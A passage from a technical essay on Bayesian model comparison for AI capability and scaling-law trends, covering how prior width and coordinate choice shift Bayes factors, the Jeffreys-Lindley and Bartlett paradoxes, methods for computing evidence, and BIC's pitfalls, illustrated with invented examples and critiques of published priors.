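| 30 | 6 | 0.499 | 3.12 | 3.41 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.500 | 3.12 | 4.61 | 0.23 | 19% |

Between r = 10 and r = 100, the fitted curvature changes by 1% and the fit is the same to two decimal places, but the Bayes factor goes from 2.2 in favour of curvature to more than 4 against it. An analyst who checked only whether the fitted curve was sensitive to the prior would miss this reversal.

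With a normal prior centred on zero, the Bayes factor reaches a maximum of about 5.5 near r = 2.3, but a wide enough prior can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A very narrow prior does little harm, because it makes the curved form practically straight and the Bayes factor approaches 1.

For large r, the formula is close to e^(z²/2)/r, so the winner changes when r passes e^(z²/2). With z = 2.5 this happens at about r = 23, or τ = 4.5. The threshold rises steeply with the strength of the data:

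| z | Straight trend wins if the prior is wider than |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 7 standard errors |
| 2.5 | about 23 |
| 3 | about 90 |
| 4 | about 3,000 |
| 5 | about 270,000 |

At z = 2, two analysts with different but sensible priors could easily favour different forms. Only an absurd prior would reverse the result at z = 5. These figures assume normal priors. A prior with a different shape would change them somewhat, and ruling out negative q would nearly double the Bayes factors at large r.

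### The Jeffreys-Lindley and Bartlett paradoxes

An ordinary significance test of the same estimate would reject the straight trend, because an estimate 2.5 standard errors or more from zero would occur only about 1.2% of the time if q were zero, below the usual 5% threshold. With r = 100 and even prior odds, the Bayesian analysis instead gives the straight trend a probability of 81%.

Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) traces it to Harold Jeffreys, who noticed in 1939 that the two kinds of test depend differently on the amount of data. In 1957, Dennis Lindley showed that a test can reject a hypothesis at the 95% level even when the hypothesis has a 95% posterior probability. With a normal prior and even prior odds, this requires an r of about 130.

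There are two ways to reach such a large r. In the Jeffreys-Lindley version, the prior stays fixed and the standard error shrinks as data accumulate. If z stays at 2.5, the estimate must shrink too. With τ = 2, an r of 100 means a standard error of 0.02 and an estimated curvature of 0.05. This is tiny compared with the curvatures expected under the curved form's prior, so it is not so strange that the straight trend wins. If the true curvature were 0.5, a standard error of 0.02 would put the estimate about 25 standard errors from zero, and the curved form would win under any reasonable prior.

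In the other version, the data stay the same and only the prior gets wider, as in the table. M. S. Bartlett pointed out, also in 1957, that Lindley's formula left out the length of the prior's range. Once it is included, the result depends directly on that length. In *The Lindley paradox*, LaMont and Wiggins (2016) work through the consequence for a microscopic bead that an experimenter may have moved. As the prior on the displacement becomes infinitely wide, the estimated position stops depending on the prior, but no finite displacement is large enough to conclude that the bead has moved. They call this the Bartlett paradox.

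For capability trends, the Bartlett version is the bigger danger. If the prior is as wide as the standard error from a single measurement, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, reaching r = 130 would take about 17,000 measurements. A capability trend has a few dozen points at most, but a carelessly wide prior can reach the same r with that few.

Still, r can grow faster than it would from added points alone, because the standard error of a curvature also depends on the record's length. Doubling that length, with new models appearing at the same rate, cuts the standard error by a factor of about 5.7. An analyst who reuses the same prior on a longer series therefore applies a stricter test of curvature than before.

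### A defect or a real claim?

The prior's influence on parameter estimates fades as data come in, but its influence on a comparison of forms never does. The statistician Robert Kass, whom Cousins quotes, complains that Bayes factors are "contaminated by a constant that does not go away asymptotically". José Bernardo, another critic, objects that with enough data the method will accept a false hypothesis whenever the truth lies within roughly a standard error of it, and that the analyst can't tell when this happens.

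LaMont and Wiggins describe the effect of a vague prior as a loss of resolution, because a displacement must be larger before the analysis detects it. They warn that this could lead a laboratory to buy more sensitive equipment or collect far more data than it needs. A forecaster might similarly wait another year for evidence of an acceleration that was already visible.

A wide prior is still a definite claim, and a form should lose evidence when that claim turns out to be wrong. With τ = 20, the curved form assigns 96% probability to a growth rate that changes by more than 2 doublings a year, every year. If the trend starts at 3 doublings a year and the horizon at 4 hours, a typical value of q = 20 would raise the horizon to 34 million hours within twelve months. An analyst who expected such growth and then observed q = 0.5 would have good reason to abandon the curved form. The penalty seems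 unfair only because nobody who sets τ = 20 believes that q is likely to be that large.

Several statisticians have made related points about wide priors. Jeffreys argued that merely suggesting that a parameter might be zero implies some presumption that it is small. David Cox thought that the alternatives worth considering usually lie fairly close to zero. Edward Leamer called a prior that is definite about zero but vague about everything else "a peculiar and unlikely blend of knowledge and ignorance".

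Cousins answers that physicists routinely have this blend. In one search for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon, he puts the scale of his prior at about 10⁻⁸ and the experiment's planned sensitivity at 10⁻¹². That makes r about 10,000, so a signal has to be 4.3 standard errors from zero before the Bayes factor favours it. Physicists also have a strong reason to take zero seriously, because the established theory predicts it to within the experiment's accuracy.

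A capability forecaster is in nearly the opposite position, because no theory predicts a curvature of exactly zero and a plausible prior is not thousands of times wider than the standard error. Some statisticians think a hypothesis like q = 0 deserves no probability of its own in such cases, and on that view the analyst should report q = 0.5 ± 0.2 without comparing the forms. But the comparison can make sense even if the trend isn't exactly straight. Cousins shows that the results barely change if q = 0 is replaced by a small region around zero, as long as the region is much narrower than the standard error. In the invented example, the region within 0.02 of zero would be narrow enough.

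The reply is right about what a Bayes factor measures, but it works only if the analyst believes the prior. For priors that someone might hold about the curvature, say τ between 0.2 and 2, the probability of curvature stays between 69% and 85%. Reasonable disagreement about τ doesn't reverse this modest preference. The comparison favours the straight trend only if τ is above 4.5, so that a typical curvature changes the growth rate by at least 9 doublings a year every year. METR's doubling times for the whole record and for the period since 2024 correspond to about 1.9 and 4.1 doublings a year. An analyst shouldn't set the prior from the same data, but these rates show how extreme a prior with τ above 4.5 would be.

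### Equal numbers of parameters

The Ockham factor can also separate two forms that have the same number of parameters. The classic example comes from psychology, where two laws relate the felt intensity y of a stimulus to its physical intensity x. Fechner's law is logarithmic, and Stevens's is a power law:

$$y = a + b\log x \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = a\,x^{b}.$$

Fechner's law and Stevens's law each have two parameters. For a sensation that grows with the stimulus, Fechner's curve always flattens. Stevens's curve flattens if the exponent b is below 1, is straight if b equals 1 and steepens if b is above 1. Hanover College gives the judged length of lines as an example of a straight response and pain as an example of a steepening one.

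Stevens's law can therefore fit more kinds of data, but this flexibility lowers its evidence when both laws can fit the data. Suppose the responses clearly flatten and the prior on b puts half its probability above 1. That half contributes almost nothing to the average likelihood, so the evidence for Stevens's law falls by a factor of 2. This reduction would disappear if the analyst had good reason to restrict b to values below 1.

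The difference can be much larger than 2. Myung, Pitt and colleagues, in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, compared two models of how people combine two cues, such as sight and sound, when they sort a stimulus into a category. If the cues separately support the category with strengths θ and λ, between 0 and 1, the models give the probability of choosing it as

$$\frac{\theta + \lambda}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\theta\lambda}{\theta\lambda + (1-\theta)(1-\lambda)}.$$

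The averaging and multiplicative models have the same number of parameters. But if one cue is neutral, at 0.5, the average must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, while the multiplicative model can produce any probability between 0 and 1. Myung and colleagues found that the multiplicative model can produce about 6,248 times as many distinguishable probability distributions as the averaging model.

They then generated artificial data from each model and checked which model each of three selection rules picked. AIC and BIC penalise a model only for its number of parameters, though the size of BIC's penalty also depends on the sample size. The third rule, minimum description length (MDL), adds a penalty for the number of distinguishable distributions in the model. It approximates the log evidence under a prior that weights all those distributions equally.

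| Model that generated the data | Sample size | Wrong choice by AIC or BIC | Wrong choice by MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 20 | 51% | 0% |
| Averaging | 150 | 17% | 0% |
| Multiplicative | 20 | 0% | 11% |
| Multiplicative | 150 | 0% | 0% |

When two models have the same number of parameters, AIC and BIC choose the one that fits better, and the multiplicative model often fitted the noise in the averaging model's data better than the averaging model did. MDL sometimes made the opposite mistake when data were scarce. In a second pair of models, the more complex one could produce only about 1.8 times as many distributions as its rival, and the choice of rule made much less difference.

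Capability trends closely parallel the psychological laws. The curves u = k + mt^p and u = k + m log(t + t₀) both have three parameters. With m positive, the first can slow down, stay straight or speed up, while the second can only slow down. If progress does slow down, the second should score somewhat higher because it allows only that outcome, but a score that only counts parameters gives it no such advantage.

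### Ways to compute the evidence

The curvature example has an exact formula because all its distributions are normal. Most of the forms on the list have no such formula, so the analyst has to approximate the integral.

The obvious way to estimate the evidence is to draw parameter values from the prior and average their likelihoods. The estimate is right on average, but a wide prior makes the method very inefficient. At r = 100, only 1.6% of the draws fall within two standard errors of the best value of q. With three such parameters, about 4 draws in a million would land near the peak. Importance sampling avoids this waste by drawing from a distribution closer to the posterior and reweighting the draws to correct for the difference. As Knuth and colleagues warn, it works poorly when the weights become extreme, since a few draws then determine the estimate.

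Most analysts already have draws from the posterior, because Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard way to fit Bayesian models, produces them. The harmonic mean estimator reuses these draws to estimate the evidence by averaging the reciprocals of their likelihoods and inverting the result, but the estimate can be wrong. In the curvature example, the posteriors at r = 10 and r = 100 are almost identical, so two sets of draws would look the same, but the evidence differs by a factor of nearly 10. In theory the estimator reflects this difference through extremely rare draws far from the peak, but those draws never appear in a run of ordinary length.

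**Laplace's method** replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. If Σ is the covariance matrix of that distribution and D is the number of parameters, the approximation is

$$Z \approx (2\pi)^{D/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}\;\ell(y \mid \hat\theta)\,g(\hat\theta).$$

The Laplace approximation needs only the posterior's peak and the curvature around it, so it takes almost no computing time. It is exact in the invented example, but it can fail badly when the posterior has several peaks or a long tail. The posterior for a break date often has several peaks, one for each gap between data points where a bend would fit. The posterior for the ceiling of a barely bending logistic curve has a tail that stretches towards infinity.

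**The Savage-Dickey ratio** applies when one form is a special case of the other. It follows from the formula that Rougier and Priebe use, which holds at any parameter value and so also at q = 0. There, the curved form has the same likelihood as the straight one, and averaging over u₀ and g turns it into the straight form's evidence. Therefore

$$\frac{Z_{\text{straight}}}{Z_{\text{curved}}} = \frac{P(q = 0 \mid y)}{g(q = 0)},$$

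with both densities taken from the curved form. At r = 10, the prior density at zero is 0.199 and the posterior density is 0.091. The ratio is 0.46, which matches the Bayes factor of 2.2 for curvature. The analyst has to fit only the larger form, but its prior on the shared parameters at q = 0 must match the straight form's prior. The ratio is also hard to estimate when the data are very clear, because hardly any posterior draws then lie near zero.

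Chib's method, which Llorente and colleagues describe in detail, applies the same formula at a point of high posterior probability and estimates the posterior density there from the MCMC run. It doesn't require one form to contain the other.

**Bridge sampling** combines draws from the posterior with draws from a second distribution v(θ) of known density, often a normal distribution fitted to the posterior. For a weighting function h(θ),

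$$Z = \frac{\text{average of } \ell(y \mid \theta)\,g(\theta)\,h(\theta) \text{ over draws from } v}{\text{average of } v(\theta)\,h(\theta) \text{ over draws from the posterior}}.$$

A good choice of h gives most weight to the region where the two distributions overlap, so no single draw dominates. Bridge sampling is less sensitive than importance sampling to a poor match between them, but it still depends on the MCMC run having found every important peak.

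**Nested sampling** starts with, say, 500 points drawn at random from the prior. The analyst repeatedly removes the point with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a new random point from the prior whose likelihood is higher. Each step shrinks the remaining share of the prior by about 0.2%. Adding up each discarded likelihood, multiplied by the share of the prior removed with it, gives the evidence. The method works with several likelihood peaks if some of the points land on each of them. It also works well with wide priors, since making the prior ten times wider in one parameter adds only about 1,150 steps. The hard part is finding a new random point above the current likelihood, which becomes slow when there are many parameters.

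For a smooth, nested comparison like the curvature example, the Savage-Dickey ratio is usually enough, and Laplace's method is a quick check on it. Forms with breaks or ceilings are better suited to bridge or nested sampling, ideally both, because two methods that work differently are less likely to miss the same peak in the posterior. The serious errors come from missing a peak. An error of 0.1 in the log evidence changes a Bayes factor by only about 10%, which is small next to the tenfold effect of the prior's width.

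### BIC and breaks

The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, is the most popular shortcut because it needs only the best fit, the number of parameters D and the number of data points n. It approximates the evidence as

$$Z \approx \ell_{\max}\; n^{-D/2},$$

so each parameter costs a factor of √n. With 30 points the cost is 5.5. In the curvature example, the best curved fit is 22.8 times as likely as the best straight one, and BIC gives a Bayes factor of about 4.2.

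BIC doesn't remove the problem of choosing a prior, even though none appears in its formula. It roughly corresponds to a prior that contains as much information as a single observation, so r = √n. For 30 points, τ = 1.1 and the exact Bayes factor with this prior is 3.7. The implied width is sensible here only by luck, because the calculation doesn't account for how much growth rates plausibly change. Cousins finds it puzzling that anyone would praise the Ockham factor as a crucial part of Bayesian reasoning and then set it by the precision of the measuring apparatus.

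It also isn't always clear what to count as n. LaMont and Wiggins point out that averaging the data in pairs halves n and changes BIC, but leaves the estimate and its standard error the same. Time horizons are an extreme case. If 30 models each make six runs at 228 tasks, an analyst could count 30 time horizons or 41,040 runs. With the same estimate and standard error, counting time horizons gives a Bayes factor of 4.2 for curvature, while counting runs gives 0.11.

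BIC comes from Laplace's method after dropping every term that doesn't grow with n, including the one that contains the prior's width. Rougier and Priebe warn that dropping these terms isn't safe when comparing models, because log n grows so slowly that they can still matter in very large samples. They advise estimating the evidence directly. Their decomposition also shows that when BIC's penalty differs from the true flexibility, an analyst who uses BIC is in effect adding a penalty to the evidence or removing one, usually without a reason.

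Each break in Caballero and colleagues' functional form adds three parameters, so with 30 points BIC penalises one break by a factor of 30^1.5, or about 164, and three breaks by a factor of more than 4 million. The penalty assumes that all three parameters of each break can be estimated more and more precisely as the number of points grows, but no amount of data can narrow down the location and sharpness of a break whose slope change is zero.

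In the decomposition, a parameter whose posterior equals its prior adds nothing to flexibility. Suppose the data show no sign of a break anywhere and the prior on the slope change is 5.5 standard errors wide, the width that BIC implies for 30 points. The evidence for a break at any given location is then lower by a factor of about 5.6. This factor is the same for every location and degree of sharpness, so averaging over them doesn't change it, and BIC's penalty of 164 is about 30 times too large.

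The error can change which form the comparison favours. Suppose instead that a break improves the fit by z = 3 if it falls within a particular tenth of the possible locations and makes no difference elsewhere, and that its sharpness hardly matters. The Bayes factor for a break is 14 in the favourable tenth and 0.18 elsewhere. The average over all locations is about 1.6, slightly in favour of a break. The best fit with a break has 90 times the likelihood of the best fit without one, so BIC approximates the Bayes factor as 90/164, or 0.55, which favours the unbroken curve.

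BIC can also be too lenient. If the prior on the slope change is 100 standard errors wide, and the data show a clear break that only 1% of the possible locations could explain, the true penalty would be around 10,000. An analyst testing for a break can avoid the problem by fitting the broken form and applying the Savage-Dickey ratio to the slope change alone. The ratio remains exact because every location and sharpness gives the same unbroken curve when the slope change is zero.

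## Setting priors: how the choice of coordinates changes the winner

A prior that is flat in doubling time and one that is flat in growth rate can cover the same curves but spread probability differently among them. This can change a form's evidence, and therefore which form wins.

### The change-of-variables rule

A prior gives probability to curves, whatever name the parameter has. If doubling times between 4 and 5 months have a probability of 10%, then growth rates between 2.4 and 3 doublings a year must also have 10%, because these are the same curves. For a parameter θ rewritten as φ, this requirement gives

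$$g_\phi(\phi) = g_\theta(\theta)\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right|.$$

The last factor is the amount of θ that each unit of φ covers. Since each curve keeps its likelihood, the evidence stays the same:

$$Z = \int \ell(y \mid \theta)\, g_\theta(\theta)\, d\theta = \int \ell(y \mid \phi)\, g_\phi(\phi)\, d\phi.$$

Rewriting a form in new coordinates doesn't affect the comparison if the analyst transforms the prior correctly. But an analyst who sets a new flat prior after changing coordinates may be using a different prior. Arina (2013), in *Bayesian analysis of multiple direct detection experiments*, a review of searches for dark matter, notes that two flat priors agree only if the map between the coordinates is linear. Converting months to days is linear, but converting doubling time to growth rate, or a floor to its logarithm, is not.

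Arina describes a common rule of thumb, which is to use a flat prior when a parameter's rough order of magnitude is known and a log-uniform prior when it isn't. A log-uniform prior is flat in the logarithm of the parameter θ, so its density is proportional to 1/θ. The rule is fine for estimating a well-measured parameter, since either prior gives nearly the same answer, but it is much less safe for comparing forms.

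### An example with a floor

Suppose we fit a power law with a floor to an invented loss curve whose lowest observed loss is 2.0, and estimate the floor at 1.70 ± 0.05. The standard error is small compared with the range of the prior, so the prior affects the evidence only through its density at 1.70.

| Prior on the floor | Density at 1.70 | Evidence compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
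| Log-uniform, 0.001 to 2 | 0.077 | 6.5 times lower |
| Log-uniform, 0.000001 to 2 | 0.041 | 12 times lower |
| Uniform, 0 to 10.8 | 0.092 | 5.4 times lower |
| Log-uniform, 0.001 to 10.8 | 0.063 | 7.9 times lower |

The choice of prior can change the winner when the form with the floor is compared with a rival that fits about as well, such as a broken power law with no floor, and the rival's priors are kept fixed. If the form with the floor wins by a factor of 3 under the first prior, it loses by a factor of 2.2 under the second and 4.1 under the third. The shift from the first prior to the third is a factor of about 12, which is enough to turn even odds into "moderate" evidence on the scale that Arina uses to grade Bayes factors. The plain power law loses badly under every prior in the table because the estimated floor is 34 standard errors from zero.

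The log-uniform prior does so poorly because it gives every factor of ten the same probability. Floors from 0.001 to 0.01 get as much as floors from 0.1 to 1. With a lower limit of 0.001, about 61% of the probability is on floors below 0.1 and only 9% is on floors above 1. Lowering the limit to 0.000001 puts almost half of the probability on floors below 0.001, which are indistinguishable from no floor in any experiment with losses above 2. A log-uniform prior needs a lower limit above zero, and the choice of that limit determines how much of the "floor" form's prior probability goes to curves that are effectively plain power laws.

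The result also depends on the prior's upper limit. Setting it at 2, the lowest observed loss, uses the data to choose the prior. An alternative that doesn't depend on the data is the loss of a model that gives every possible token equal probability. For 50,000 tokens, this is the natural logarithm of 50,000, or 10.8. With that limit, the uniform prior beats the log-uniform one by a factor of only 1.5 (last two rows), so most of its original advantage came from using the data to set the limit.

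### Doubling time and growth rate

Suppose an analyst thinks the doubling time of a capability lies between 2 and 12 months. A flat prior has a density of 0.10 per month throughout. The same curves have growth rates between 1 and 6 doublings a year, and a flat prior on those has a density of 1/5. Carried over to doubling times d in months, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{12}{d^2} = \frac{2.4}{d^2}.$$

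| Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Density, flat in doubling time | Density, flat in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 months | 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 months | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.10 | 0.017 |

Switching from the first prior to the second multiplies a form's evidence by 24/d², where d is the fitted doubling time in months. If two forms share this parameter and its prior, and their fitted values are close, the switch multiplies their evidences by nearly the same number and the Bayes factor hardly changes. For example, it changes by 10% if the fitted doubling times are 4.2 and 4.0 months.

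The cancellation fails when the shared parameter takes different values in the two forms. In the quadratic trend, u = u₀ + gt + qt², the parameter g is the growth rate at t = 0. Suppose the straight-line fit has a doubling time of 6 months throughout a four-year record, while the quadratic fit's doubling time falls to 4 months by the end. If the analyst sets t = 0 at the end of the record, switching to a prior flat in growth rate favours the quadratic trend by a factor of (6/4)² = 2.25. If t = 0 is in the middle of the record and the models are evenly spaced in time, both fits have a doubling time of 6 months there, and the effect disappears. The choice of t = 0 is therefore worth reporting.

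It also fails when only one form has the parameter. A broken trend has a second growth rate, for the period after the break, that an unbroken trend lacks. Suppose the priors on the earlier growth rate cancel, and a prior on the later one that is flat in doubling time gives a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of a break. If the trend sped up to a doubling time of 4 months, switching to a prior flat in growth rate raises the Bayes factor to 3. If the trend slowed to 10 months, the switch lowers it to 0.48, which favours the unbroken trend. So a flat prior on growth rates makes a slowdown harder to establish than a speed-up, which few analysts who choose it would intend.

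A log-uniform prior avoids this problem. The logarithm of the growth rate is a constant minus the logarithm of the doubling time, so a prior flat in one is flat in the other. This makes it a reasonable default for doubling times, where the limits are a factor of 6 apart, but it was a bad choice for the floor, where they were a factor of 2,000 or more apart.

### Asking about curves

Priors are easier to set by thinking about predictions than about parameters, because many people have an opinion about how long a task AI systems will be able to do in two years, but few have one about the parameter q. Priors can be set this way using the prior predictive distribution, which is the range of curves and data that a form and its prior imply before fitting.

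From a starting horizon of 4 hours, the prior flat in doubling time gives a median horizon of 43 hours after two years and a 10% chance of a horizon above 1,000 hours. The prior flat in growth rate gives a median of 512 hours and a 40% chance of exceeding 1,000. An analyst who doesn't know which parameter should have a flat prior can probably still judge which forecast is closer to what she believes.

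It's best to ask for medians and other percentiles, because they carry over directly between coordinates. If half the probability lies below a doubling time of 5 months, half lies above 2.4 doublings a year. Suppose the analyst's median is 5 months and she is 90% sure that the doubling time is between 2.5 and 10 months. A normal distribution for the logarithm of the doubling time matches these answers, and it gives a normal distribution for the logarithm of the growth rate too.

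Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, give an example where a flat prior was misleading and the choice of coordinates made little difference. A survey of about 3,000 people suggested that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have girls, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a flat prior, the true difference has a 50% chance of exceeding 8 points. A flat prior on another scale, such as log-odds, would give practically the same result, because all the probabilities are far from 0 and 1. Both priors give substantial weight to huge differences, but known differences in the share of girls between populations are around half a point. A normal prior with a standard deviation of half a point reduces the estimate to 0.2 points.

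Prior predictive checks can also expose priors that nobody could believe. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) studies learning curves, which show a model's performance during training. An earlier prior for such curves, by Domhan and colleagues, put almost all its probability on invalid ones, such as those with accuracies above 100%. The paper's prior keeps only curves that stay between 0 and 1 and end higher than they start. If 99% of a prior's curves are impossible and have practically no likelihood, discarding them multiplies the evidence by 100. A form with a carelessly broad prior can therefore lose to one whose author checked the prior by plotting sample curves.

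Eliciting priors is hard because most analysts have already seen the data. Someone who knows METR's chart can't easily reconstruct what she would have expected in 2019, and a prior that matches the chart suspiciously well means the same data has been used twice.

### Learning the prior from earlier curves

A hierarchical model replaces the analyst's opinion with a record of similar cases. Each earlier curve k has its own exponent b_k, and the model treats these exponents as draws from a common distribution,

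$$b_k \sim N(\mu, \tau^2),$$

whose centre μ and spread τ it estimates from all the curves together. The common distribution then serves as the prior for the next curve. *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023), a paper on how structures vibrate, explains the idea with straight lines whose slopes and intercepts have shared distributions. A power law is a straight line on log-log axes, so the same model applies to it directly. The technique is also familiar from website experiments, where *Rapid and Scalable Bayesian AB Testing* (2023) notes that analysts can learn the typical size of an effect from past experiments and use it in later ones.

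For example, suppose five earlier curves have exponents of 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their mean is about 0.25, and their true spread, after removing the part due to measurement error, is about 0.045. Adding the uncertainty in the mean gives a prior of roughly 0.25 ± 0.05 for a sixth curve. A full analysis would make it somewhat wider, because five curves give only a rough estimate of the spread. The choice of coordinates matters little for this prior, because the logarithm is nearly linear over such a narrow range.

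At 0.25, the learned prior has a density of about 8, whereas a uniform prior from 0 to 2 has a density of 0.5. If one form gets the learned prior and the other gets the uniform one, the first starts with an advantage of up to 16 to 1. For a fair comparison, the analyst has to fit every form to the same earlier curves and learn each form's prior from those fits.

The new curve must also resemble the old ones. Researchers expect, from work on language models, that the best use of compute increases data and model size at about the same rate, giving a ratio of exponents near 1. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) trained models on written descriptions of molecules and found a ratio of 1.75, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 2.30. A tight prior learned from language models would have pulled this estimate towards 1. A more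 basic problem for capability trends is that there are few comparable series to learn from.

### Jeffreys priors

Jeffreys also proposed a rule that produces the same prior in every coordinate system. The density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data could distinguish neighbouring values of the parameter. With normal errors of known size σ and a single parameter,

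$$g(\theta) \propto \sqrt{I(\theta)}, \qquad I(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial f(x_i,\theta)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2.$$

For a straight trend in the logarithm of the horizon, f = u₀ + gt with u₀ known, the derivative with respect to g is t. This doesn't depend on g, so the Jeffreys prior is flat in the growth rate. Applying the rule to the doubling time d gives the 1/d² density from before, which is the same prior written in terms of d.

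This settles which coordinates to use, but for a reason unrelated to AI progress. Fast growth gets more probability per month of doubling time because the data can distinguish fast doubling times more finely. The answer also changes with the measurement scale. If the errors are constant in minutes and the only data point comes one year after a known starting level, the Jeffreys density is 32 times higher at 6 doublings a year than at 1.

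The rule often fails to give a usable evidence. A flat prior from minus infinity to infinity is not a proper probability distribution, so the analyst has to choose limits, and the width between them enters the Ockham factor as usual. Gelman and colleagues object more broadly to automatic priors of this type. The usual arguments for such priors assume a lot of data and a strong signal, and the priors can perform badly when the signal is weak. A dozen or so time horizons with a slight bend are much closer to the weak-signal case.

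Jeffreys priors make the most sense when the forms have bounded parameters and the analyst has no other information. The minimum description length rule, which distinguished the averaging and multiplicative models of cue combination, corresponds to using a Jeffreys prior.

### Matching priors across forms

Giving two forms "the same" prior can be unfair when a parameter means different things in each. Suppose both the power law with a floor and the shifted form pass through losses of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5 at scales of 1, 10 and 100. Solving for the parameters gives these curves:

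| Form | Exponent b | Floor | Loss at a scale of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Shifted form | 0.14 | 2.37 | 2.39 |

The curves agree at all three scales, but a uniform prior from 0 to 2.2 on each curve's floor would allow the first curve and exclude the second. A prior on the exponent centred at 0.3 would also favour the first.

The analyst can avoid this problem by putting the prior on the losses at three scales within the observed range, based on which losses seem plausible there and not on the measured losses. To calculate the evidence for each form, the analyst draws sets of three losses from this prior, solves for the form's parameters and averages the likelihoods of the resulting curves. Equivalently, the change-of-variables rule converts the prior on the losses into a prior on the parameters, with a determinant of derivatives in place of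 the single derivative. Both forms then have nearly the same prior predictions over the observed range, so the evidence mostly reflects how well their curves fit between and around the chosen scales.

The match isn't perfect, because the forms can't always reach the same losses. If the first two losses are 4.0 and 3.0, the third can be anywhere from 2.25 to 3.0 under the power law with a floor, but only up to about 2.91 under the shifted form. The analyst has to either discard the sets of losses a form can't reach and rescale what remains, or count those sets as failures. Rescaling treats the restriction as part of the form's hypothesis, so the form gains evidence if the data fall in the range it can reach, whereas counting the sets as failures removes that gain.

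When one form has more parameters than another, matching cannot set the priors on the extra ones. A broken trend can share its starting level and average growth with a straight one, but the straight trend has no break location or change in slope to match. The penalty for these extra parameters reflects a real difference between the forms, and the analyst has to defend the priors on them directly. Matching also does not constrain what the forms predict beyond the data, where the two curves in the table already disagree.

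### Priors in published fits

Published Bayesian fits of scaling laws show how much these choices vary. The fits were meant to give good predictions or parameter estimates, and their priors weren't used to compare forms by their evidence. The priors may be adequate for prediction or estimation and still be poor choices for a Bayes factor.

The exponent is the easiest parameter to compare, because rescaling the input doesn't change it. Wadell and colleagues used a uniform prior from 0 to 2 for the exponents of both model size and data. This puts half of the probability on exponents above 1, where a tenfold increase in scale removes more than 90% of the corresponding part of the loss. Lee and colleagues fitted several forms by MCMC as baselines for their own method. For the power law, the power law with a floor and the shifted form, they gave the logarithm of the exponent a normal distribution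 with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. The median exponent is then 0.135, where a tenfold increase removes only 27%, and exponents above 1 have a probability of about 2%. Although both priors look vague, the uniform one favours faster improvement with scale. The lognormal prior has about 6 times the density of the uniform one at an exponent of 0.135, and about a ninth of its density at 1.

Floors also differ between kinds of data, so a prior on the floor doesn't carry over from one kind to another. Wadell and colleagues gave the logarithm of the floor a normal prior centred on a floor of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 2, and called it "slightly optimistic". It puts 95% of the probability between 0.0002 and 0.5. That suits their molecular models, the largest of which reached a loss of 0.029 in the runs used for the fit. In the invented example above, where the floor is near 1.70, the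 same prior would have a density of 0.004 there, and the evidence would be over 100 times lower than under the uniform prior from 0 to 2.

Their priors on the coefficients have a less obvious effect. In the term A/N^α, where N is the number of model parameters, A is the contribution to the loss of a model with a single parameter, and nobody has any intuition about such a model. Wadell and colleagues centred their prior for A on 500, based on earlier work with language models, with a 95% range from about 10 to 25,000, and made it independent of α. If α is 1 and A is at the top of that range, the term adds 0.064 to the loss of their smallest model, which has 393,000 parameters, but only 0.0025 at 10 million parameters. So although the prior on α is flat, the joint prior favours small exponents if model size has a noticeable effect on the loss. Their estimate of α still came out close to 1,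 so the data from 138 training runs evidently outweighed the prior.

A better coordinate would be the size term's contribution at a typical model size in the experiment, say 50 million parameters, just as one might move t = 0 to the middle of a trend. Gelman and colleagues discuss a related problem in which the data determine one combination of two parameters well but another poorly. They cite Fuglstad and colleagues, who recommend writing the prior in coordinates that run along and across the poorly determined direction. For a power law with a floor, this direction combines a lower floor with a smaller exponent, so the analyst should check the prior along it in particular.

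The MCMC priors that Lee and colleagues list are stranger. They rescaled the inputs so that the largest was 1, or 1,000 for the plateau form. Taken as printed, the priors have these consequences:

| Form | Prior as printed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | a uniform from −1 to 0.5 | Two thirds of the curves have negative errors |
| Power law with a floor | a uniform from 0 to 1.5, floor uniform from 0 to 1 | In two thirds of the curves, the value at the largest input is above 1 |
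| Shifted form | log d uniform from 0 to 1 | By the largest input, the log-log slope has fallen to between 27% and 50% of its initial value |
| Plateau form | log a uniform from 1 to 1,000 | Nearly every curve stays at the guessing level |

Some of these may be misprints, since a range from 1 to 1,000 would make far more sense for a than for its logarithm. But if the entries for the shifted form are right, its prior excludes the plain power law (d = 0) and allows only curves that are already levelling off. This gives the shifted form an advantage on a curve that is levelling off, because its prior puts no probability on straight lines, but would count heavily against it on a straight curve. Removing the negative values of a would triple the plain power law's evidence.

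For their own method, Lee and colleagues came closer to a prior on curves. They trained a neural network on artificial curves drawn from the prior to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. This approach needs only random draws from the prior, so the prior doesn't need a convenient formula. For each segment of a curve, they drew the highest value uniformly from 0.2 to 1.2 and the lowest value uniformly between 0 and the highest. They adjusted the other settings by eye until the artificial curves looked like real ones. An automatic search over 60 alternative settings later improved the predictions only slightly.

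Adjusting a prior by eye is a reasonable, if informal, way to learn from earlier curves. It becomes a problem if the analyst later compares forms on any of the same curves, because each form's evidence then depends partly on how much effort went into adjusting its prior. Using separate curves for the two steps avoids this, and loses little data when hundreds of training curves are available. With a single capability trend, the analyst would have to set aside part of the trend itself.

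## Breaks and ceilings inside and beyond the data

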